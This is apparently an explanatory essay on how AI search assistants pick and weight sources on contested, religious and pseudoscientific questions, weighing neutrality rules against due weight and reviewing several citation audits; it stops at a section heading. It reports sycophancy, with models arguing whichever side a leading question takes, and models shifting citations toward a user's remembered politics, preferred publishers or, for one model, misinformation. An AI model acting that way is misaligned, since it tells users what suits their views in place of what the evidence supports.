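An earlier revision of the Spec, from August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. For example, someone who asks where divers found Pharaoh's chariot wheels assumes that divers found them, as Ron Wyatt claimed. An assistant that responds with a balanced account of possible locations accepts his claim too.

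Anthropic's published instructions focus more on how Claude should present arguments than on how much space it should give each view. In the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, *System Prompts* says that when Claude is asked to explain or defend a position, including an empirical one, it should give the best case that the position's defenders would make, present it as theirs, and end with opposing views or disputed facts, even if it agrees with the position. Claude should be cautious about giving opinions on political topics "where debate is ongoing", and it may decline to give a one-word answer to a complex, contested question.

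The passage has no rule about how much space each view should get and does not mention sources. If a user asks for the case for homeopathy, Claude should write a defence and then add something about the evidence against it, but Claude decides how long that addition is and how to source it. Claude also has to judge whether a debate is ongoing. Americans still argue about whether humans are warming the climate, though climate scientists largely settled the question long ago. The newer prompt for Claude Opus 5 likewise leaves the choice of pages mostly to the model.

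Wikipedia's neutrality policy, by contrast, depends on sources throughout. Editors must represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, and ignore how common a view is among the public or Wikipedia's own editors. They can leave out the views of a tiny minority entirely. For example, the general article on the Earth does not need to discuss people who think it is flat. The policy also allows verdicts, since editors are supposed to state uncontested facts as facts and attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

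A separate guideline covers fringe theories, meaning ideas that depart sharply from the mainstream view in their field. An article about such a theory should make clear how experts regard it. Often no expert has written about it, so the guideline allows a kind of parity, in which editors may answer a claim promoted only by amateurs by citing knowledgeable critics who also published outside academic journals. This partly solves the problem of data voids. For Wyatt's wheels, it would let an editor cite the detailed rebuttals by other conservative Christians without waiting for an Egyptologist to write one.

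Neutrality rules depend on who decides which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of outlets whose reliability they have often debated. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site and later became one of its best-known critics, thinks the list shuts out too many conservative and religious publications and wants to abolish it. The list's defenders answer that editors look at an outlet's record of accuracy and argue their case in public. That is a fair defence of the process, but editors can still judge an outlet wrongly, and any error changes how much room each view gets.

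The US government has a neutrality rule for the AI systems it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set two principles for language models. The first is that they should be truthful on factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is that they should be nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build in ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires federal agencies to put these principles into new contracts, and into existing ones where practicable. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

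Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, lists the memo as in force from that date. The memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Sources play a minor part in the federal rule. The order does not define "reliable information". Every vendor has to supply a use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also request further details, and only these include features that make a model cite its sources, along with system prompts and the vendor's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo also gives agencies no guidance on what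 to do if truthfulness and the appearance of neutrality conflict, as they would if most of the accurate sources on a topic supported one side.

### Fairness to sides and fairness to sources

Some invented numbers make this conflict easier to see. Suppose 100 news outlets lean towards side A and 100 towards side B, and that 80 of the A outlets and 40 of the B outlets meet a standard of reliability. An assistant could choose its citations in several ways:

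| Method | Citations to A | Citations to B | Citations below the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from qualifying outlets | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Half from each side, any outlet | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Half from each side, qualifying outlets only | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The 67% is A's share of the qualifying outlets, 80 of 120. The 40% is the share of citations that go to non-qualifying outlets when each group supplies half the citations, since a fifth of A outlets and three-fifths of B outlets fall short (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6). If the assistant takes half its citations from each group's qualifying outlets, B gets half the citations with a third of the outlets, or 1.5 times its share. A reliable B outlet is then twice as likely to be cited as a reliable A outlet, because the same number of citations goes to 40 outlets instead of 80.

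Choosing at random among qualifying outlets is fair to the outlets but gives the sides unequal coverage. It assumes that the qualifying standard is fair and that the number of outlets on each side is meaningful, which it may not be. If a donor set up 40 competent new sites on side B, B's share would rise from 33% to 50% even though no one had discovered a new fact.

An assistant that takes half its sources from each side, with no standard for choosing them, ignores credibility. This is defensible if the user wants to know what each side is saying, but it is a poor way to find out what happened.

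An appealing compromise is to give both sides equal space and cite only credible outlets. This is reasonable for a question like whether abortion should be legal. On a factual question, however, it can create false balance even when every source is reliable, because it gives both sides the same space whatever the evidence.

None of these methods gives due weight, because they sort outlets by political side and not by what they report. Suppose the question is whether a certain tax cut raised revenue, and all 80 reliable A outlets and 30 of the 40 reliable B outlets report that it did not. That is 110 of 120 outlets, or 92%. An assistant that split its answer 67 to 33 would give the dissenting view four times the space it deserves.

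Any bias in the standard also affects the result. Suppose 60 of the B outlets deserve to qualify, but the raters wrongly fail 20 of them. If the assistant chooses at random among qualifying outlets, B should get 43% of the citations but gets only 33%. B would also get 33% if only 40 of its outlets were reliable, so someone has to examine the ratings, not just count citations, to tell a biased standard from a real difference.

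### Whether credibility ratings are partisan

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news outlets and found that they generally correlated highly. The ratings are therefore not arbitrary, but their agreement is weak evidence of fairness, because raters with similar politics could share the same bias.

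Asking people whose politics differ is more informative. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When they weighted Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equally, the results correlated at 0.90 with professional fact-checkers' ratings. The sites ranged from major newspapers to producers of fake news, so much of that agreement concerned easy cases. It is weaker evidence about whether people could agree on two established newspapers with opposite politics.

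Mosleh and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of check in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites, and even when only Republicans did. Mosleh and colleagues found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality sharing in seven other datasets, with people from 16 countries.

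They conclude that a politically neutral policy against misinformation can be expected to penalise one side more. Likewise, in the example of the invented outlets, B's smaller share does not by itself show that the standard is unfair. The study also does not show that any particular standard is fair. Twitter could still have been biased, and what users share does not measure how many reliable outlets each side has. But prejudice among liberal experts does not easily explain the Republican-only ratings.

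An assistant may have no list of ratings and rely on what its model learned about outlets in training. Yang and Menczer (2025) tested that kind of judgment in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* by asking nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. The models' rankings correlated at 0.79 on average with one another but only at 0.50 with those of human experts, so the models often departed from expert opinion in the same ways. All nine had a liberal bias in their default settings. Telling a model to act as a partisan shifted its ratings strongly towards outlets aligned with that party.

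Those models are old, and they rated outlets by name rather than picking pages during a search. Still, the effect of partisan roles is a good reason to take OpenAI's rule against guessing seriously, because an assistant that quietly adopts a user's politics might also adopt the user's view of which newspapers to trust.

Critics of rating organisations have mostly targeted NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists score news sites out of 100. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, reported in 2021 that left-leaning outlets averaged 93 and right-leaning ones 66. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, called the company part of a "censorship cartel" in a letter to the heads of large technology firms. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and include whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners. It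 also says it publishes its reasons, and it points to conservative outlets that score higher than liberal rivals.

Neither argument is decisive. A 27-point gap could come from biased raters, real differences between the outlets, or both. A biased rater could still give some conservative outlets high marks. A more convincing test would have people of different politics score the same articles with the outlets' names removed. Transparency accounts for a quarter of NewsGuard's points, so an outlet can lose marks without publishing anything false. A user who treats the score as a measure of accuracy will misread it.

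Researchers have tried giving models source descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check, but critics object that its small team makes many subjective judgments. Its ratings broadly agree with those of larger organisations, so they are not eccentric, but all of these organisations could share a bias.

Even perfectly fair ratings of news outlets would help little with questions of doctrine, where the best source may be a small journal that no company has rated.

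### What false balance does to readers

The choice between equal space and due weight matters more because, as experiments suggest, readers often can't recognize misleading balance. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned people to read different news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read an article with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided appeared to account for much of the lost certainty.

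Giving both sides equal space may mislead users about expert consensus, even if the assistant also says how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016) tested something close to this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All the participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each position, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one.

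However, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found in *When fairness is flawed* that reminding readers of the broad agreement among experts weakened the effect of false balance in climate change coverage. Together, these results suggest that an assistant should state the balance of evidence outright, but that doing so will not fully make up for a badly proportioned answer.

An assistant can follow due weight and still present the losing side. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, O'Keefe (1999) combined many persuasion experiments. Compared with messages that ignored opposing arguments, those that raised and refuted them were more persuasive, while those that mentioned them without refuting them were less persuasive. A good answer on homeopathy would therefore mention that many patients feel better after taking a remedy, and explain that most colds get better anyway.

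These studies all used news stories or other prepared messages, not answers from an assistant, and they mostly measured opinions shortly afterwards. The effect of an AI answer could be larger, because readers rarely open the sources behind it, or smaller, because they can ask follow-up questions.

### Religion as pseudoscience, religion as policy

If a developer wants one rule for all contested topics and so treats religion like pseudoscience, the assistant will consult the wrong experts. Suppose a user asks what Judaism teaches about the Exodus. Under a fringe-theory rule, the assistant looks for the mainstream scientific view, finds archaeologists, and explains that a mass departure probably did not happen. The answer may be accurate, but it doesn't tell the user what Judaism teaches.

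The parity rule for fringe theories also does harm here. Citing an informed amateur against Wyatt makes sense when no specialist has replied to him. But if an assistant treated a rabbi's commentary as a fringe claim, the same rule would let it cite a sceptic's blog in reply, even though a great many scholars have written carefully about rabbinic commentary. Credibility filters could add to the harm by marking down a religious site because it represents the tradition, which is what makes it a good source.

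Treating religion like a policy dispute causes errors. Most policy arguments are about what people should do, so an assistant can reasonably set out the main positions and let the user choose. But many questions about what a religion teaches have correct answers, whether or not the teaching is true. For example, the Catholic Church teaches that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ. An assistant that said views differ on whether the Church teaches this would be wrong, even if it sounded even-handed.

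The policy model also tends to add an opposing side even when the question doesn't need one. Under an instruction like xAI's to represent all parties, an assistant could give half of an answer on music in Islam to critics of the religion, who have no part in the disagreement between the jurists. If the assistant instead allotted space by number of followers, as it might for political parties, Karaites would be almost entirely left out of an answer about fire on the Sabbath, even though their reading explains what the rabbis were arguing against.

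On historical questions, the policy model leads to false balance. An answer about the Exodus would give equal space to believers and archaeologists, as if the number of people who left Egypt were a matter of values. Wikipedia's neutrality policy handles this case better. Its editors use sacred texts as primary sources and modern historical, archaeological and scientific work as secondary ones. Editors can report believers' objections to a critical history of their faith if reliable sources have documented them, but they do not remove the history.

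Exempting religion from factual scrutiny altogether would be a mistake too, because religious people make empirical claims as well as doctrinal ones. The question "Does prayer heal the sick?" involves both kinds. *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer* (Benson et al., 2006) randomly assigned 1,802 heart-bypass patients to groups and had strangers pray for some of them. Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, complications occurred in 52% of those who were prayed for and 51% of those who were not. The rate was 59% among patients who knew that strangers were praying for them.

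An assistant should report that result plainly, because it is good evidence against the claim that strangers' prayers reduce complications after surgery. The assistant should give no verdict on whether God hears prayers, because the trial cannot show that. It can add that many Jews and Christians reject such experiments because Deuteronomy forbids putting God to the test. That objection explains why some believers give the trial no weight, but it is not a reason to call the medical evidence mixed.

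## What audits show on political and debated questions

Researchers study how assistants choose sources by asking them many questions and classifying the pages they cite. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Most queries came from topics trending on Google and X in July and August 2025, or from related questions that Google suggested. Only 2,281 (4%) came from a collection of controversial questions. Entertainment and sport together made up more than 40%, so the results describe everyday searching better than political searching.

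| Engine | Version | Cited sites with a credibility rating | Median popularity rank of cited sites (1 = most popular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5 Instant | 29% | 713 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 20% | 3,805 |
| Perplexity | Sonar | 17% | 1,362 |
| Grok | 3 | 17% | 2,507 |
| Google AI Mode | Not disclosed | 17% | 1,809 |
| Copilot Search | Not disclosed | 16% | 3,912 |
| Google | Ordinary search | 18% | 746 |
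| Bing | Ordinary search | 9% | 2,412 |

The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first pages of Google and Bing results averaged 10.3 links. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%.

Of all the sites found, 37% came only from the AI engines, 38% from both kinds of engine and the rest only from Google or Bing. The 37% probably overstates the difference in what readers see, because it pools six AI engines against two ordinary ones. It also counts sites rather than citations, so a blog that Copilot cited once gets the same weight as Wikipedia. The overlap on individual queries is more informative. Perplexity's answers included an average of 41% of the sites on Google's first page, and Grok's included 5.5%.

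Every AI engine except ChatGPT cited less popular sites than Google did. Amani and colleagues found that models tend to cite the more popular pages among those they receive. Both findings can be true because the pages a model receives may be more obscure overall than those Google shows its users.

### Scoring whole sites

Zhang and colleagues took their scores from Media Bias/Fact Check. Political leaning runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and they rescaled credibility so that −10 is the least factual and +10 the most. About half the ratings were categories without numerical scores, so they gave those sites the average score for their category.

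Bing ranked as the most credible engine and Gemini as the least. Perplexity, Copilot, Grok and AI Mode fell between Bing and Google. All eight engines leaned left on average, including the traditional search engines Google and Bing, so the AI models can't fully explain the lean. Sites scoring below −5, towards the far left, made up 6.4% of those Gemini cited.

The credibility ranking doesn't deserve much weight. Some of Bing's lead comes from linking to itself, since bing.com has a high score of 6.3 and made up 28% of Bing's scored sites. Much of the reason Gemini scored low is that 41% of its scored citations were to Wikipedia, which has a score of −0.9. Anyone who trusts Gemini less because of this result is partly penalising it for citing an encyclopaedia. Wikipedia also gets the same score whether the article cited is a closely watched one on homeopathy or a neglected biography.

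Most cited sites had no score, because Media Bias/Fact Check mainly covers news. Citing an unrated site would not affect the result, whether the source was an excellent university page on the Exodus or a terrible blog.

Zhang and colleagues also call Grok the least neutral of the AI engines, because only 16% of its answers had an average political score of exactly zero. This is an odd test of neutrality, because an answer that cites one site at −8 and another at +8 would pass, but one that cites only a site at −0.5 would fail.

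### News outlets in real conversations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used data from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask questions, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The data included 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the 366,087 citations, 9% went to news outlets.

Yang measures an outlet's political leaning by its audience, using the accounts of more than 1.5 million Twitter users matched to voter registration records. An outlet counts as left-leaning if mainly Democrats shared it. The quality scores combine several sets of expert ratings.

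| Models from | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | High quality | Share of the 20 most cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 75.2% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 72.8% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 28.5% |

(Google's three political shares add up to 102.3%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press 12.2%. Some of this concentration may be healthy. Many newspapers reprint reports from these two agencies, and an assistant that cites the agency instead of the reprint is using the closeness rule sensibly, as a tie-breaker. But a local paper with its own reporter at the scene has little chance of being cited if two agencies receive about a third of the citations.

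In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets had a detectable effect on which answer users preferred. They tended to choose the longer one. A company that trains its models on such votes will therefore get little pressure from users to improve the sources its models cite.

Right-leaning outlets received almost no citations, but how far citations lean left depends on who labels the outlets. Yang's audience scores put the New York Times and CNN in the centre, while *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) treats both as left-leaning. It finds a clear left lean in ChatGPT and Claude because they mostly cited those two outlets and the Washington Post. With Yang's labels, much of that lean would disappear. The study selected ten outlets for the models to use, but 99.4% of Gemini's citations were to other sources, so it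 provides little evidence about Gemini.

None of these audits shows which pages the models read but did not cite. If a search returns ten left-leaning articles and no right-leaning ones, even a model with no political bias will cite only left-leaning articles. A fair standard of reliability can also produce unequal results, as the previous section explained. To find out whether the model itself is biased toward certain outlets, researchers have to control which search results it receives.

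### The effect of a publisher's name

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how models cite news articles from 2024 that carried left- or right-leaning labels. They found that the outlet influenced a model's citations more than the article's content did. In controlled experiments, a publisher's identity affected how often models cited it even when several outlets had covered the same story.

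*Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on tasks including summarising news and judging its political slant. The models' output was consistently biased towards the known politics of the outlet named, more strongly in some models than in others. An automated method of rewriting the prompt reduced the bias.

A preference for certain outlets' names can be reasonable. An outlet's name is evidence of its record of accuracy as well as its politics, and a careful reader would also trust some newspapers more than others before reading the article. But a model that relies on the name may misjudge a good article in a poor newspaper or a bad one in a good newspaper. Dai and colleagues warn that a few outlets could have disproportionate influence on what people see.

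### How DeepTRACE checks an answer

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI answers present both sides and whether their citations support their claims, neither of which can be learned by counting outlets. They put 303 questions to nine public AI search and research systems and reported results as of August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that collects arguments on disputed issues, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

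A language model, GPT-5 by default, first splits each answer into statements and marks the ones that help answer the question. The method then produces two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source listed. The citation grid records which sources each statement cites. The support grid records which sources back the statement, whether or not the answer cites them there. Two scores follow:

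citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all pairs in which a listed source supports a statement

Suppose an answer has seven citations, and in four of them the source supports the statement it is cited for. The answer's citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. If there are ten pairs in which a listed source supports a statement, the answer has cited four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

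For debate questions, GPT-5 also sorts the statements by whether they agree with the question's slant, disagree with it or are neutral. An answer counts as one-sided unless it has at least one statement on each side. "Deep research" in the table means a mode that searches for longer and writes a report.

| System | One-sided answers | Relevant statements with no support | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
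|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put citation accuracy in the deep research modes at 40–80%. The lower end is uncertain because they give Gemini's figure as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. In ordinary search modes, You.com, Perplexity and Bing's chatbot scored 40–68%, and GPT-5 scored below 40%.

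Other figures also need checking. Perplexity's research reports averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, or three to four per report. Yet only one relevant statement in 40 had support from any listed source. These figures could both be true if the accurate citations were mostly attached to irrelevant statements, but under the judge's instructions, sentences with a citation are almost always relevant. The figures for Copilot conflict in the same way. Citation accuracy is probably more reliable than the share of unsupported statements, though human annotators agreed only moderately with the judge about support (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks).

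Even with a generous allowance for such errors, a citation in most of these systems has a substantial chance of pointing to a page that doesn't support the sentence. On a question like whether Islam permits music, an assistant could credit a ruling to a jurist who never gave it.

### Is a one-sided answer a fault?

DeepTRACE's debate questions are leading. For example, GPT-5's deep research mode argued for a ban when asked "why should we ban bottled water?" and against one when asked why we should *not* ban it. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with the user's view. But the model could equally be doing what the user asked, and either report would be useful to a student preparing for a debate.

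The argument against one-sided answers is that many people phrase a question this way when they want to know what to think. In its report opposing a bottled water ban, GPT-5 cited a study of a university that threw away 8.5% more plastic bottles after a ban because students bought other drinks. Someone who asks why bottled water should be banned would want to know that too. A short note on the strongest opposing evidence would barely inconvenience the debating student and could change the other reader's mind. In its published instructions, Anthropic asks Claude to do roughly this when it defends a position.

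DeepTRACE's measure of one-sidedness can penalize correct answers to settled questions. If a user asks "Why does homeopathy work better than placebo?", a good answer says that it doesn't and explains why patients feel better anyway. If every relevant statement in that answer disagrees with the claim, DeepTRACE would mark the answer as one-sided. Adding a false argument for homeopathy would improve the score. DeepTRACE doesn't check whether answers are correct, so it cannot detect this kind of false balance.

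"Why does Islam forbid music?" is different because jurists disagree about whether Islam forbids it. An answer that gives only the reasons for forbidding music misinforms the user about Islam, so it is fair to call the answer one-sided.

The threshold is also very low, since an answer passed if even one statement went against the user's slant. Longer answers have more chances to include one, which may partly explain why GPT-5, whose deep research reports averaged 142 statements, did better than Copilot, whose answers averaged 37.

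A more useful test would be to ask each question in both directions and compare the facts in the two answers. An assistant may reasonably stress different arguments when asked for different sides. But if it describes the same study as strong in one answer and worthless in the other, the user's wording has changed its judgment of the evidence.

### What an assistant remembers about the user

A user's slant can also reach the model without appearing in the question, because many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) used a framework called TRACE (unrelated to DeepTRACE) to test whether such memories change which sources a model cites.

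The experiment used five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections: what their consequences would be, whether fraud was likely to play a role, how voters could stay informed, whether recent stories might affect the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre and three from the right, according to the ratings organisation AllSides. The tenth made a false claim or promoted a conspiracy theory. The model saw each article's title, URL and first 40 words, and could open the full text.

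Hagar tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in early October 2026. Each model answered with no memory and with each of nine memories, placed in a hidden message just before the question. Two memories gave the user's party, two gave an occupation, and three named a publisher the user liked to read. Another recorded the user's distrust of the mainstream media, and the last, a placebo, recorded that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. Ten runs of each combination made 6 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 3,000 trials.

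To measure political balance, Hagar took the first three articles cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles. Two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning one give a score of −0.33.

| Memory | Outcome | Change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher is among the first three citations | +33.0 points |
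| Likes a centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points |
| Is a Republican | Balance of the first three citations | +0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | Same | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Same | +0.123 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | The misinformation article is cited anywhere | +6.3 points |

The publisher effects were large and held up in every check. When a memory named a right-leaning publisher, the share of GPT-6 Luna's answers with that publisher among the first three citations rose from 8% to 58%. The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so they mostly moved the preferred publisher nearer the top.

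A user who likes reading the *Washington Examiner* may be glad to see it listed first, but may not want it as the authority on every question. For the question about election fraud, the right-leaning publisher was *American Thinker*, and a user would have no way of knowing that an old remark about reading habits had moved it up the list.

The Republican memory had a smaller effect, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. Among individual models, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a significant shift. Choosing different sources may not break OpenAI's rule against guessing a user's viewpoint, but it could easily lead a model to adopt one.

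The experiment also provides better evidence of a left lean than the audits of live search do. Without any memory, all six models cited more left-leaning than right-leaning articles among the first three, with balances from −0.10 to −0.36, although the search results contained equal numbers of each. However, some right-leaning articles may have matched the questions less well. For three questions, Hagar had too few such articles from real assistants' citations and had to search for more.

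### Misinformation and media distrust

The 6.3-point rise in citations of misinformation is much less secure than the publisher effects. It averages very different results:

| Model | No memory | Media distrust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% | +30 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% | +14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% | −6 points |
| The three GPT models | 0% | 0% | 0 |

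Only the change for Opus was statistically significant on its own. When Hagar reanalysed the data with a statistical method designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate for the three Claude models was 6.5 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The safest reading is that this memory affected Opus 5.5 and may not affect the other models.

A citation also doesn't show that the model endorsed an article, because Hagar counted an article even if the model cited it to criticise it. The misinformation articles rarely appeared among the first three citations. According to the memory, the user distrusted the media and was also developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms. A model might reasonably mention a false claim about mail ballots to such a user to correct it. To find out whether this happened, someone would need to read the answers and record how each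 one treated the article.

### Why another study found little effect

Mochizuki and Noguchi asked assistants about party positions on behalf of invented users and found that the users' profiles made almost no difference to the kinds of publisher cited. The two experiments measured different things, so their results only appear to contradict each other.

The most important difference between the studies is probably what they counted. Mochizuki and Noguchi sorted citations into broad categories, such as one for a party's own site and another for news media and companies. If a conservative profile led a model to replace CNN with Fox News, both would count as media and the result would not change. Hagar's measures were designed to detect that swap.

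Some questions also left more room than others for choosing sources. The party's website is the obvious source on its position on free markets, whoever is asking, but no source has the same standing on whether fraud will affect an election. None of the profiles named a favourite publisher, which was by far the strongest cue in TRACE, so it is fairer to compare them with Hagar's Republican memory, which had a modest effect.

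Fixed search results may have made the effect easier to see. Every model in TRACE had three right-leaning articles to choose from, whereas a live search might return none. But a live search lets a profile influence the queries as well as the citations, so it could also strengthen personalisation. The studies also tested different models, and all three of Mochizuki and Noguchi's were older than Hagar's six.

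Even the broad categories show small signs of personalisation. Mochizuki and Noguchi compared users who shared the party's ideology with users who opposed it. On American questions, the mix of publishers differed slightly but significantly between the two groups for Claude and Gemini, while GPT-5 showed no significant difference.

The questions and answers have been published, so someone could settle part of the disagreement by scoring the same citations for each outlet's political leaning. If the conservative and progressive profiles still gave the same results, the explanation would have to be in the questions, the search or the models.

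Neither design reproduces the memory of a commercial app, which may hold hundreds of facts about a person, some of them contradictory. Most audits avoid the issue by testing an assistant that has no stored information about its user. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used private browsing and turned off ChatGPT's memory, so their figures may not describe the sources that a long-time user sees.

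## What audits show on pseudoscience, and whether citations lead to the original

People with different politics can reasonably disagree about which newspapers an assistant should cite. Sources are easier to judge when fact-checkers have already debunked a claim, because the people spreading it are poor authorities on whether it is true. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 such claims to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Qwen Chat, all with search switched on, in the second half of 2025.

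### Debunked claims

They took 20 claims each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and reworded them so that a search would be less likely to return the fact-checks the claims came from. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as a believer who wanted it confirmed.

To measure credibility, they looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They also counted government sites and research publications as credible and known disinformation sites as low in credibility.

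| System | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

Even a 2% rate adds up over a long list of sources. GPT-5 cited about three times as many sources per conversation as Perplexity, and each source was about three times as likely to be low in credibility. As a result, about one in seven GPT-5 conversations cited a disinformation site.

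The share of low-credibility sources also varied by topic. It was 4.6% for GPT-4o on the war in Ukraine, while no assistant's share was above 1.3% on health. Across the four assistants, the researchers found about 130 disinformation sources on the war and tied roughly three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Asking as a believer raised GPT-4o's overall share from 1.8% to 2.7%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and made no real difference to Perplexity's.

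The health result may not apply to homeopathy. Every claim in the test came from a published fact-check, and the two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of their conversations. Fact-checkers mostly write about claims that are spreading quickly, and they have little reason to examine individual homeopathic remedies.

Google search had a similar problem with creationism before AI answers existed. In 2015, when people asked what happened to the dinosaurs, its answer box quoted Answers in Genesis, a group that believes the Earth is a few thousand years old. The group's page closely matched the question, and most palaeontologists were not writing for people who typed it.

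GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower reasoning mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. This is encouraging, but certain kinds of questions may have triggered the switch, which could also explain the difference.

### How an answer can be faithful to a bad source

Vykopal and colleagues also measured groundedness, the share of an answer's factual statements that its cited pages support. A language model split each answer into short statements, compared each one with the five most relevant passages from the cited pages, and labeled it as supported, contradicted or neither. Groundedness was 86.0% for Perplexity, 84.5% for GPT-5, 82.8% for GPT-4o and 74.1% for Qwen Chat.

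Suppose a user asks about a homeopathic hay fever remedy, and the assistant answers only with statements copied accurately from the manufacturer's website. The answer would score 100% on both groundedness and DeepTRACE's measure of citation accuracy. Every statement in it could still be wrong, because both scores measure only whether the answer matches the page, not whether the evidence supports what the page says.

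To deal with this, the researchers scored support from credible and low-credibility sites separately. Only about 1% of statements had support from low-credibility sites, but when Qwen Chat cited at least one such site, about 60% of the statements in its answer matched what those sites said. The 60% figure probably comes from only about two dozen conversations. The method also ignores unrated sites, which probably include those of many remedy manufacturers.

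The difference between the scores for overall support and credible support is a poor guide to how much of an answer depends on weak sources. On health, Qwen Chat's cited pages supported 77.3% of its statements, yet the credible pages among them supposedly supported 80.8%. That is impossible if both figures cover the same statements and passages.

The method sensibly leaves out reported claims, such as "posts online say that the vaccine contains microchips". Otherwise, an answer that described a false story to rebut it would appear to rely on that story. But none of these measures shows whether the assistant's verdict was right.

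### Questions about conspiracy theories

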